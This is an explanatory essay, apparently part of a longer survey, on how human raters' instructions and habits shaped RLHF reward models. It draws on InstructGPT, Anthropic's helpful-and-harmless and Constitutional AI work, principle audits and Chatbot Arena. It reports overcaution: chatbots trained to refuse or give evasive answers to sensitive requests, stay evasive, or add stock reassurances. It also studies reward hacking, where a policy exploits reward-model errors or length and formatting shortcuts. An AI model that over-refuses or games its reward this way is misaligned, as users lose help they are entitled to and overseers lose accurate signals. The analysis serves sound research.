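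The instructions changed over the course of the project as the researchers corrected confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. The most important change came in the final evaluations. During training, raters were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", Ouyang and colleagues wrote. The evaluation guidelines still let raters prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice.

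The researchers said they chose the first ordering because putting harmlessness first would mean training the model to refuse some requests, and they hadn't decided which ones. A refusal that is right for one customer may be wrong for another, and a model can also learn to refuse innocent requests. Still, the raters were following the researchers' instructions when they rewarded a different order of priorities from the one the researchers valued. InstructGPT mostly did what users asked, even where that could cause harm, and when asked outright for toxic text it produced far more than its predecessor, GPT-3. Truthfulness suffered less. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, possibly because false answers are usually unhelpful too.

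In another case the raters may have followed the instructions too closely. Ouyang and colleagues had told them to reward "epistemic humility", meaning that an answer should acknowledge uncertainty. The trained model sometimes hedged without reason. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that raters had come to favor hedged answers and that the reward model had picked this up, though they didn't test it. If so, the likely reason is that a rater can spot a phrase such as "it depends" at a glance but has to know the subject to judge whether the doubt is justified.

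### Text, selection or correction

Two surveys emphasize different remedies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) links the high agreement in the 2020 project to the researchers' hands-on relationship with their raters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls clear and unambiguous instructions a fundamental requirement, and warns that without them systematic bias can enter the feedback and then the model. The three OpenAI projects support the case for close supervision somewhat better, but they can't settle the question.

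Clearer instructions can probably improve agreement only so far. In 2020, the researchers had written the instructions and knew what they meant, yet they agreed with each other only 73% of the time on Reddit summaries. Better wording alone is therefore unlikely to raise contractors' agreement much above that. But adding text can still fix a specific omission. In 2019, one line telling raters to prefer a good paraphrase to a copied sentence might have changed many choices.

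The evidence on the effect of selecting raters is mixed. Both later projects selected people who agreed with the researchers, which must have raised average agreement somewhat. But when Stiennon and colleagues left out the choices of raters with lower agreement, the reward model didn't improve. Since they had already fired the worst raters, this shows only that a second round of selection added nothing.

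The most striking figure in favor of correction comes from the 2020 researchers. Their agreement with each other ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, but it reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. These were the same people working from the same text, so discussion seems to have made the difference. But people who have just argued over a pair of summaries naturally end up with the same answer, so the figure doesn't show how much of the agreement would carry over to pairs they hadn't discussed.

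Pay, pace, the number of options and the starting model also changed between 2019 and 2020, so the rise in agreement can't be credited to any single change. A proper test would randomly assign raters to short instructions, long instructions, or long instructions with regular feedback, have them all compare the same answers, and check their choices on new pairs that the researchers had judged separately. Training a reward model on each group's choices would then show whether the differences persist. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the effects of different instructions and rating screens on the data and the model needed more study.

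Such a test would still use the researchers as the standard. That was reasonable for Reddit summaries, where the 2020 project defined a good summary as one that the researchers judged good. Stiennon and colleagues warned against using the same standard for tasks on which people reasonably disagree, and thought that members of the affected groups should help define good behavior and work as raters. A screening test based on agreement with researchers can work against this aim, because it may reject a pharmacist who knows that the researchers' answer about a drug dose is wrong.

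### Raters under contract

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found no further information about OpenAI's raters after InstructGPT, either for GPT-4 or for later work. OpenAI did make its written guidance more public. The first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) was meant to serve as guidelines for researchers and raters, though the company had not yet used it in that form.

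InstructGPT's raters seem to have had decent jobs. They worked full time in a small team, and of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and 18 that the work was enjoyable. About half of the team didn't answer, and some of them may have been unhappy. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that their raters' preferences were shaped by being paid and by who gave them the instructions.

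Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, describes a more distant arrangement. The AI developer and a data company agree on a long document of instructions, and the data company's workforce then delivers comparisons in weekly batches, for example over six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data is supposed to be visibly improving the model. The raters therefore have only a few weeks to learn what counts as good work, and they learn it partly from which batches the buyer accepts.

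Instructions keep changing during such a contract. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* recommends a shared spreadsheet where raters record unclear cases, which the leads on both sides may then discuss and answer. The guide advises against endlessly editing a single document or leaving clarifications in a chat channel, where new raters will struggle to find them. Otherwise, a rater who joins late may work from instructions that no longer match what reviewers accept, and the practical way to find out is to see which judgments the reviewers reject.

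Raters are usually checked by having an expert review a sample of their choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method suits preference data badly. Two careful people can prefer different answers, so a disagreement with the expert may be a difference in taste rather than a mistake. If pay or further work depends on the result, a rater does better by guessing what the expert would choose than by judging the answers. Stiennon's raters faced a similar incentive, but they could ask the researchers questions, and matching the researchers' taste was the stated goal of that task.

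Liu and colleagues propose to measure a rater's self-consistency instead, and to tie a bonus to the measured quality. They assume that a rater handles some comparisons with care and, when tired or out of their depth, answers the rest at random. If v is the share handled with care and p the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A, the recorded probability is

v · p + (1 − v) / 2

If 20% of raters' choices are random and the rest favor response A 90% of the time, raters pick A 82% of the time overall. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between A and the other response falls from 2.20 to about 1.52. Random choices shrink every preference toward zero but don't favor any type of response.

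The 2019 project suggests that hurried raters don't always choose at random. Suppose they read carelessly in one comparison out of five and pick the longer answer each time they do. If a careful rater would find two answers equally good, the longer one then wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%, or 60% of the time. This matches the 60% lean toward length used as an example earlier, worth 0.41 in reward. Self-consistency checks would probably miss this habit, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

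## Anthropic's crowdworkers and the rewarding of evasive answers

While OpenAI trained and corrected a small team of raters, Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not try to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret both words as they saw fit. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgments would be about as useful as a smaller set that researchers had checked closely.

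### Two kinds of conversation

A worker typed a message to a language model, saw two replies, and chose one to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with tasks such as editing a document and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they practiced red teaming, which meant trying to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery. Here they chose the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one in training.

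This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic left out those in which the worker had marked the weakest possible preference.

Anthropic chose workers for the quality of their writing and didn't screen them for agreement with its researchers. Roughly 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, expecting them to judge replies well too. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with about 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summary project. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. Open-ended conversations are probably harder to judge than summaries, so lighter supervision may explain only part of the difference.

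Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only replies that were both honest and helpful. It didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with broken links. The selected workers also received a list of suggestions through Slack, a workplace chat service. The list encouraged them to ask for a very short or very long answer and reward the model for complying. It also asked them to count confident mistakes about important matters as harmful. None of the suggestions explained how a good refusal differs from a bad one.

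### Why refusals won

Early versions of the trained chatbot gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's later models still refused many controversial questions, and after one objectionable request they could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

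The workers hadn't broken any rule. Suppose a user asks how to pick a neighbor's lock. One reply is "I can't answer that." The other declines, explains why, and suggests talking to the neighbor. A worker looking for the more harmful reply has no reason to pick the flat refusal, because it contains nothing harmful. The worker may pick the longer reply because it at least discusses the subject, and that reply then counts as the worse answer. Or the worker may see almost no difference and mark the weakest preference, in which case Anthropic drops the comparison. Either way, the reward model doesn't learn that the explanation is better.

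The structure of the conversations added to the problem. Each one continued from the more harmful reply, so it tended to get worse and good replies became rarer. Bai and colleagues concluded that the model could learn from their data what to avoid, but not what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. They called the missing skill "hostage negotiation", meaning the ability to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps persuade the user to drop it.

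The last stage of training then exaggerated the habit. To score well on harmful prompts, a model only has to recognize them and refuse, which is easier to learn than being helpful. During training, the chatbot's harmlessness scores climbed to the upper end of the range in the data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the normal range. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of 0.001, which was too weak to prevent this, and the researchers suspected the penalty was unnecessary. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which changed the balance between the two goals but did not change the workers' choices.

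Rewarding evasive answers resembles the 2019 case of the copied summaries. In both projects the instructions named one fault, invention in the summaries and harm in Anthropic's work, and raters rewarded the easiest way to avoid it. The obvious remedy is to ask for the least harmful reply instead of the most harmful, but when Anthropic tried this, some red-teamers found it confusing to provoke the model and reward its good behavior at the same time, and they often made errors. The original instruction was also useful because it let workers explore how badly the model could behave.

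### A new instruction, for the tests only

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic added a rule that when two replies were equally harmless, workers should prefer the more thoughtful and open one to the more evasive one. The rule applied only to tests that compared finished models. The human judgments of harmlessness that Anthropic used for training predated the rule.

Evasive answers therefore earned reward in training but lost points in the tests. Anthropic compared a chatbot trained only on helpfulness data with one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The second chatbot's lead on harmlessness was much smaller under the new instruction than in the earlier paper. Its harmlessness rating also fell in the later stages of training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming increasingly evasive. They think the new instruction explains much of the change, but they had also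 switched to workers from another company, Surge AI, so they can't attribute it to the wording alone.

Anthropic then stopped using human judgments of harmlessness to train its new models. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and had a language model choose between two replies according to one of them, picked at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The model judged 182,831 pairs, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. This was an early use of model graders, which developers have since adopted widely. When the model answered without first reasoning step by step, the researchers used the probability it gave each reply instead of only its choice. This worked much better, perhaps because recording only the choice treats a 55% preference the same as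 a 95% preference.

The researchers found the new chatbots "virtually never evasive", and testers rated them more harmless than the chatbots trained on human judgments. The new rule for testers favored this result. Besides replacing human judgments with a model's, the researchers had first trained the new chatbots on answers that a model had criticized and rewritten, and those answers were already rarely evasive.

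With too much training, the new chatbots developed different habits that no rater had taught them. They became overly harsh toward users who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they didn't measure by how much.

### Checking choices against a list of principles

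Anthropic published its comparisons, and other researchers have since examined them for signs that raters favored agreement with the user, among other things. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) asked how far a list of written principles could explain the raters' choices on harmlessness.

They took 21 short principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid racism and sexism" and "avoid professional advice". For each pair of answers, a judge decided which answer fitted each principle better, or that neither clearly did. Every pair then belongs to one of three types:

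- Consensus: at least one principle favors one answer, and no principle favors the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favors each answer.
- Indifference: no principle favors either answer.

Suppose a user has a headache, and the rater is comparing the answers "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". If the principle "be helpful" favors the aspirin and "refer to experts" favors the doctor, the rater has to decide which principle matters more. If a user asks for the US emergency number, and the answers are "911" and "I don't know", all the principles that apply favor "911".

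Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. Write Pref_c as 1 if principle c favors the first answer, −1 if it favors the second and 0 if it favors neither, and write Pref_a in the same way for rater a. The arbitrariness rate is

DA(a) = P(Pref_a × Pref_c = −1 for some principle c | consensus, Pref_a ≠ 0)

The product is −1 when the rater and the principle favor different answers. The rate is therefore the share of consensus pairs on which the rater chose the answer that the principles opposed. If a rater judges six consensus pairs, two conflict pairs and two indifference pairs, and goes against the principles on two of the consensus pairs, the rate is 2/6, or 33%. The conflict and indifference pairs don't count.

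Buyl and colleagues use conflicts between principles to rank them by strength. They count how often a rater sides with one principle against another, then calculate each principle's strength with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to principles instead of answers. If raters side with "avoid harm" against "be helpful" in 80% of such conflicts, "avoid harm" is stronger by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Two rankings can be compared by the share of principle pairs they put in opposite order, which is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

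### What the audit found

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset for training safe chatbots. The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs in both datasets. Where the principles agreed, people went against them in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs. The rate in PKU-SafeRLHF was 14.4% for people's general preference.

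The researchers also trained reward models on each dataset and used them to train two chatbots, built on the open models Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. The ranking columns show how far each model's ranking of the principles differed from the human ranking.

| | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking difference, Anthropic | Ranking difference, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | | |
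| Reward model (Llama-3) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model (Mistral) | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 chatbot before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 chatbot after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral chatbot before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral chatbot after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models nearly matched the human rates and learned most of the human ranking. In Anthropic's data, people gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense for workers whose job was to look for harm.

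The chatbots ranked the principles quite differently from people, and Buyl and colleagues infer that RLHF may fail to pass on raters' priorities. But the chatbots differed from people almost as much before RLHF. Training moved their rankings by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points, with standard errors of 4 to 8 points. RLHF therefore seems to have left the chatbots' judgments nearly unchanged, rather than replacing the raters' priorities with others.

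The test may also have measured the wrong skill. The researchers asked each chatbot which of two existing answers was better, but RLHF trains a model to write answers that score highly, so a chatbot could learn to write what raters like and still be a poor judge. The Llama-3 chatbot opposed the consensus on about two thirds of Anthropic's pairs, more than the half expected by chance, so it may have had trouble with the format of the question. The results also vary too much to support a general claim. Buyl and colleagues write that Llama-3 and Mistral defied the consensus more than half the time, but they report rates of only 8% and 9% for Mistral on Anthropic's data.

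### How arbitrary the choices were

The raters had never seen the principles used to call 28.9% of the choices arbitrary, so that figure is not evidence that they ignored their rules. Buyl and colleagues took the principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathers principles from users, because neither dataset came with a complete list of its own.

Some of the principles also conflicted with the instructions. If two replies are equally harmless but one is more useful, "Be helpful" favors the useful one, and if no other principle applies, the pair counts as consensus. A worker who was looking only for harm had no reason to choose the useful reply, and could follow the instructions perfectly and still count as arbitrary. Some of the preference for evasive answers may be included in the 28.9% for this reason, though Buyl and colleagues didn't count evasive answers separately.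 PKU-SafeRLHF shows a similar effect. People judging helpfulness alone went against the consensus in 20.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% when they judged safety. When judging helpfulness, they were supposed to consider only quality, clarity and relevance, so they should sometimes have chosen an answer that the other principles opposed.

Each of the 21 principles was neutral on more than half the pairs in both datasets, so the consensus on many pairs may have come from a single principle.

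OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer fitted each principle. When the researchers asked it which answer was better overall, it almost never disagreed with the consensus, which consisted of its own judgments. Two other strong models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, disagreed with the consensus on 9.3% and 15.6% of Anthropic's pairs. Neither gets tired or bored, so part of the human rate may reflect reasonable differences of interpretation. The models could also decline to choose, and the researchers left out those pairs, so the models' rates may exclude hard cases that people had to decide.

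Workers can have good reason to prefer an evasive reply. In one of Anthropic's pairs, a user asked whether people were still trying to convict Donald Trump of inciting a riot. The worker preferred a reply that called the question too broad and asked for a clearer one. The other reply falsely claimed that the Department of Justice was suing him for inciting riots. According to GPT-4o, three principles favored the evasive reply and only "be obedient" favored the false one.

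Random choices could account for much of what remains. If raters choose either carefully or at random, as Liu and colleagues assume, and careful raters always follow the consensus, a rate of 28.9% would mean that about 58% of the choices were random, since half of random choices go against the consensus. The agreement data can't rule out this much guessing. If careful people always agreed with each other, a worker who guessed 58% of the time would still agree with a careful researcher 71% of the time, more than the 63% that Anthropic measured. But the 63% can't show that workers guessed this much, because it includes pairs on which careful people disagree.

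The reward models are the best evidence that the raters' departures from the consensus were not purely due to chance. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so if chance were the only cause, a good reward model trained on the raters' choices would go against the consensus far less often than they did. Buyl's reward models still did so on 21% to 23% of Anthropic's pairs. They may have learned a habit that the raters shared, or they may have made mistakes of their own, since those trained for the audit predicted only about 75% of people's choices. In Anthropic's own check, its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which suggests that at least some of the workers' errors were random. Separating habit from chance would require collecting several judgments of each pair and checking whether people depart from the consensus on the same pairs.

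The 28.9% is therefore best understood as the gap between the workers' choices and GPT-4o's reading of a list the workers never had. This gap is a good reason not to describe a model trained on these choices as following such a list, but it is weak evidence that the workers were careless.

### Whether better principles would close the gap

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws a broader lesson from the audit using hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. A principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't settle which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, or how much weight it has against "be helpful". Someone has to decide, and preference data don't show how they did. Razeghi argues that listing more principles cannot close this gap. He recommends that developers record why they put one principle ahead of another, as judges do in written opinions,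 so that others can review the decision.

The conflict and indifference cases support him, since even careful reading would not settle them. Buyl and colleagues also point out that longer lists are less useful than they seem, because adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but probably creates more conflicts. Making principles more specific has the opposite effect.

Razeghi is less convincing about choices that go against a consensus. He would say that raters misread or ignored the text, but the workers in this audit can't have misread principles that nobody had shown them. His argument is also compatible with better wording making a substantial difference. Anthropic's original instruction covered harm but not evasiveness, and one additional rule told testers which of two equally harmless replies to prefer. They still had to decide what counts as thoughtful, but that question is much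 narrower than what counts as harmless.

A model that replaces human raters also has to interpret its guidelines. In *Constitutional AI*, the model judged each comparison by one randomly chosen principle, so chance decided which principle applied when two conflicted. The written reasons that Razeghi recommends would help an auditor more than the model in training, since a standard reward model isn't trained on them.

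Razeghi also warns against testing a model only on answers that someone else wrote. In use, a model may refuse, ask a question back or give a cautious partial answer, and a fixed set of answer pairs doesn't show how often it does each. He derives a limit on how misleading such a test can be, which depends on how much the model's own answers differ from those in the test. His warning applies to Buyl's test, in which the chatbots chose between answers and never wrote any. Anthropic's researchers discovered the evasiveness in what their chatbots wrote, and a test that only had them choose might have missed it.

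## Length and formatting in open datasets and Chatbot Arena

Buyl and colleagues could not say how many of the odd choices in Anthropic's data came from a habit the workers shared. Length is easier to study because a program can count the words in every answer and compare the counts with the raters' choices. People can see surface features such as length and formatting without checking whether an answer is right. Since 2023, several groups have used public data to measure how strongly raters reward these features and how much further the trained models go in favoring them.

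### How much of the gain was length

Earlier projects had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined it on three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT, from an OpenAI project, has about 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open-ended questions.
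- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs that a language model wrote, using prompts that steered it toward a better answer or a worse one. No person chose between them.

The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train a chatbot built on the open model Llama-7B.

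| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting chatbot, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting chatbot, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

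To separate the effect of length, the researchers sorted the answers into groups spanning 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each group. A chatbot that had learned to write better answers of the same length would show a gain there. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups. This estimate is rough because few of the trained chatbot's answers were as short as the old ones. When the researchers tripled the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the answers stayed shorter and the reward rose much less, but about 85% of the gain still came from length. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, perhaps because the starting answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

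The researchers then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone. The score was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and one of 78 tokens scored 0.5. When language models compared each trained chatbot with its starting version, they preferred the chatbots trained on length about as often as the ones trained on a real reward model.

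Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may favor long answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers generated eight answers from the starting model and picked the longest, those answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although they averaged 141 tokens against 118 for the chatbot trained on length. The researchers suspect that the trained chatbot did better because it was penalized for moving away from the starting model. Repetitive padding is unlike anything the starting model would write, so the penalty may push the chatbot to reach the target length with more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, the length-trained chatbot's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

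Either these reward models had learned little of value beyond length, or the judges' win rates were too crude to detect what else they had learned. Either possibility would be a problem for developers who rely on win rates to judge whether RLHF is working.

### How a 60% lean becomes a 98% habit

People chose the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the chatbot's answers more than doubled in length. Part of the explanation is the arithmetic of the last training stage. For one prompt, the developer maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no further gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer y, which gives

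π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

This is a standard result, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as the starting point for their own analysis. Now suppose that all answers are either long or short, and that a long answer earns d more reward than a short one. Dividing the expression for long answers by the one for short answers gives

new odds of a long answer = starting odds × e^(d/β)

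If raters choose long answers 60% of the time, the reward difference is about 0.41. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the model's odds of writing a long answer by e^4.05, or about 58. A model that started with an even split ends with odds of 58 to 1 and writes long answers about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would write them 60% of the time, matching the raters, and any smaller β would exaggerate their preference.

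The KL penalty is too small to prevent this. Moving from an even split to 98% raises the average reward by about 0.20 and the KL divergence by about 0.61, but at β = 0.1 the resulting penalty is only 0.06.

The formula also amplifies good preferences. Suppose the starting model writes four kinds of answer equally often: long or short, correct or wrong. Raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and, because the errors are hard to spot, the correct answer only 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, 98% of the trained model's answers are long and 88% are correct. About 12% are long and wrong, and fewer than 2% are short and correct. A developer who tracked only accuracy would just see it rise from 50% to 88%.

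The calculation idealizes RLHF in several ways:

- It assumes that training reaches the best possible balance of reward and penalty. Real training only approximates this, and developers often stop early.
- It assumes that all long answers earn the same reward. When rewards vary, a few answers with extremely high scores can come to dominate as β shrinks, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and this can even reverse the direction of the change.
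- It starts from an even split. If the starting model wrote long answers only 1% of the time, the same training would bring them to about 37%.
- It takes β at face value. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, so a published β means little unless the scale of the rewards is known too.

Experiments by Singhal and colleagues only partly support the formula. Raising the weight of the penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, as expected. On Stack the average fell only from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 94 to 97.

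### When a higher score stops helping

A perfect reward model would still enlarge the raters' lean in this way. Over-optimization is a different problem, caused by the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without human raters. They used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices in 90,000 comparisons, then optimized answers against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell.

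The researchers found simple formulas for the curve. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold reward is approximately

D × (a − b × D)

Here a describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and b how quickly the reward model's errors take over. The gold reward peaks at D = a/(2b), and beyond D = a/b the answers are worse than before any optimization. For reinforcement learning, ln D replaces the second D. Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better results, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

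In this experiment the gold reward defines what people want, so any decline in it means the smaller reward model is wrong. If the gold model itself rewarded padding, padding would raise the score and look like progress. A padded answer therefore doesn't prove over-optimization, since the raters may have preferred padding.

More comparisons reduce the errors, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The gain grew roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. This formula fitted their results with R² between 97% and 99%. It implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of M, so doubling the useful K requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example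 from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Raising K further than the data support brings no extra gain and risks over-optimization. Their model assumes that the labels reflect the gold reward apart from random noise, so it doesn't account for a bias that all raters share. With more data from such raters, the reward model would learn the same bias more precisely.

Direct preference optimization follows much the same curve. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), smaller models rely more on simple features such as length when they extrapolate. Correcting for length during training didn't reduce the over-optimization and may have made it worse, which suggests length was only one of several shortcuts.

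### Voters without guidelines

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking of chatbots instead of single answers. Voters get no detailed guideline, so their votes can't violate one. The votes are closer to what Coyne calls evidence, in this case about what visitors to the site like.

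In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined which traits Arena voters reward. They took 10,000 English Arena conversations collected between June and August 2024 and had a language model mark, for each of many traits, which of the two answers showed more of it. They then compared these marks with the votes. Their measure, strength, is roughly the share of pairs in which the winning answer showed more of the trait, minus the share in which it showed less. If the winner is wordier in 45 of 100 pairs, less wordy in 29, and not clearly different in 26, the strength of verbosity is 0.16.

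That is also the actual figure for verbosity in the Arena data. Structured formatting scored slightly higher, at 0.17, while factual correctness scored 0.11, confident statements 0.10 and conciseness −0.09. Voters also tended to reject answers that avoided the question, refused to answer or admitted uncertainty.

The researchers ran the same analysis on MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs.

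| The winning answer is | Arena voters | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | MultiPref GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| more structured | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| more concise | −0.09 | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

The MultiPref columns can be compared with each other because everyone judged the same pairs. Experts favored long and structured answers less than non-experts did, but the difference is small compared with how strongly both groups favored them. The Arena column comes from different prompts and chatbots, so it doesn't show that Arena voters care less about length. In PRISM, whose conversations deal mostly with values and controversial topics, raters also favored verbose and confident answers, but they preferred a more polite and less casual tone than Arena voters did.

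Findeis and colleagues caution that these are correlations. An answer with more examples is usually longer, and may win because of the examples rather than its length. The language model's marks for factual correctness also depend on its knowledge.

A developer who wants to rank highly in the Arena has reason to train for such traits anyway. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open model, but the version near the top of the Arena's leaderboard was a different, experimental one. Some users noticed that the two behaved differently. The Arena later published answers from the experimental version, and Findeis and colleagues ran the public version on the same prompts. Verbosity had a strength of 0.97 in the experimental version, meaning that this version gave the wordier answer to at least 97% of the prompts. It also used more bold and italic text (0.96) and a more enthusiastic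 tone (0.95), and was slightly worse at following the output format the user had asked for (−0.14).

Arena voters in 2024 favored verbosity and formatting, among other traits. That fits the suspicion that Meta's experimental version suited voters' tastes, though the comparison can't show why Meta built it that way or how many votes it gained from each trait.

The Arena's maintainers had introduced a partial remedy, style control, in August 2024. It adds a term for style to the ranking formula:

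P(A over B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + w × (x_A − x_B))

Here s is a chatbot's strength, x is a measure of style such as answer length, and w is the influence of that style on votes across the whole Arena. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 60% of the time, and A's answers are always longer by an amount that would win 60% of votes between equally strong chatbots. The formula then attributes A's whole lead to length and ranks the two as equals. If A's answers are longer because they are more complete, this ranking underrates A. The formula also uses one average effect for every question, although extra length may help with a tax question and only annoy someone who asks how to boil an egg.

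Style control corrects only for the styles the maintainers measure, which at first did not include an enthusiastic tone. In April 2025, the month of the Maverick episode, they added a similar control for sentiment. Both controls change the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the votes still trains on the voters' taste for style.

### Raters' taste and the reward model's exaggeration

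*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models. A language model rewrote answers so that the two in each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority of three judgments decided each pair. Four open reward models scored the same pairs.

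The reward models' choices differed from the majority's in only about 15% of the pairs on list formatting, but in more than half of the pairs on jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the models' training data, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, so the models seem to favor lists because the raters did.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign of serious miscalibration. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test records only which answer gets the higher score, not by how much. Suppose people prefer longer answers 60% of the time, and a reward model has learned this exactly. It gives every longer answer a slightly higher score, so it picks the longer answer 100% of the time, while a majority of three people picks it about 65% of the time. The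 model would then appear to be wrong in about 35% of the pairs, even though it had not exaggerated the preference. This effect can't produce disagreement in more than half of the pairs, so the results for jargon and vagueness are better evidence of a real error.

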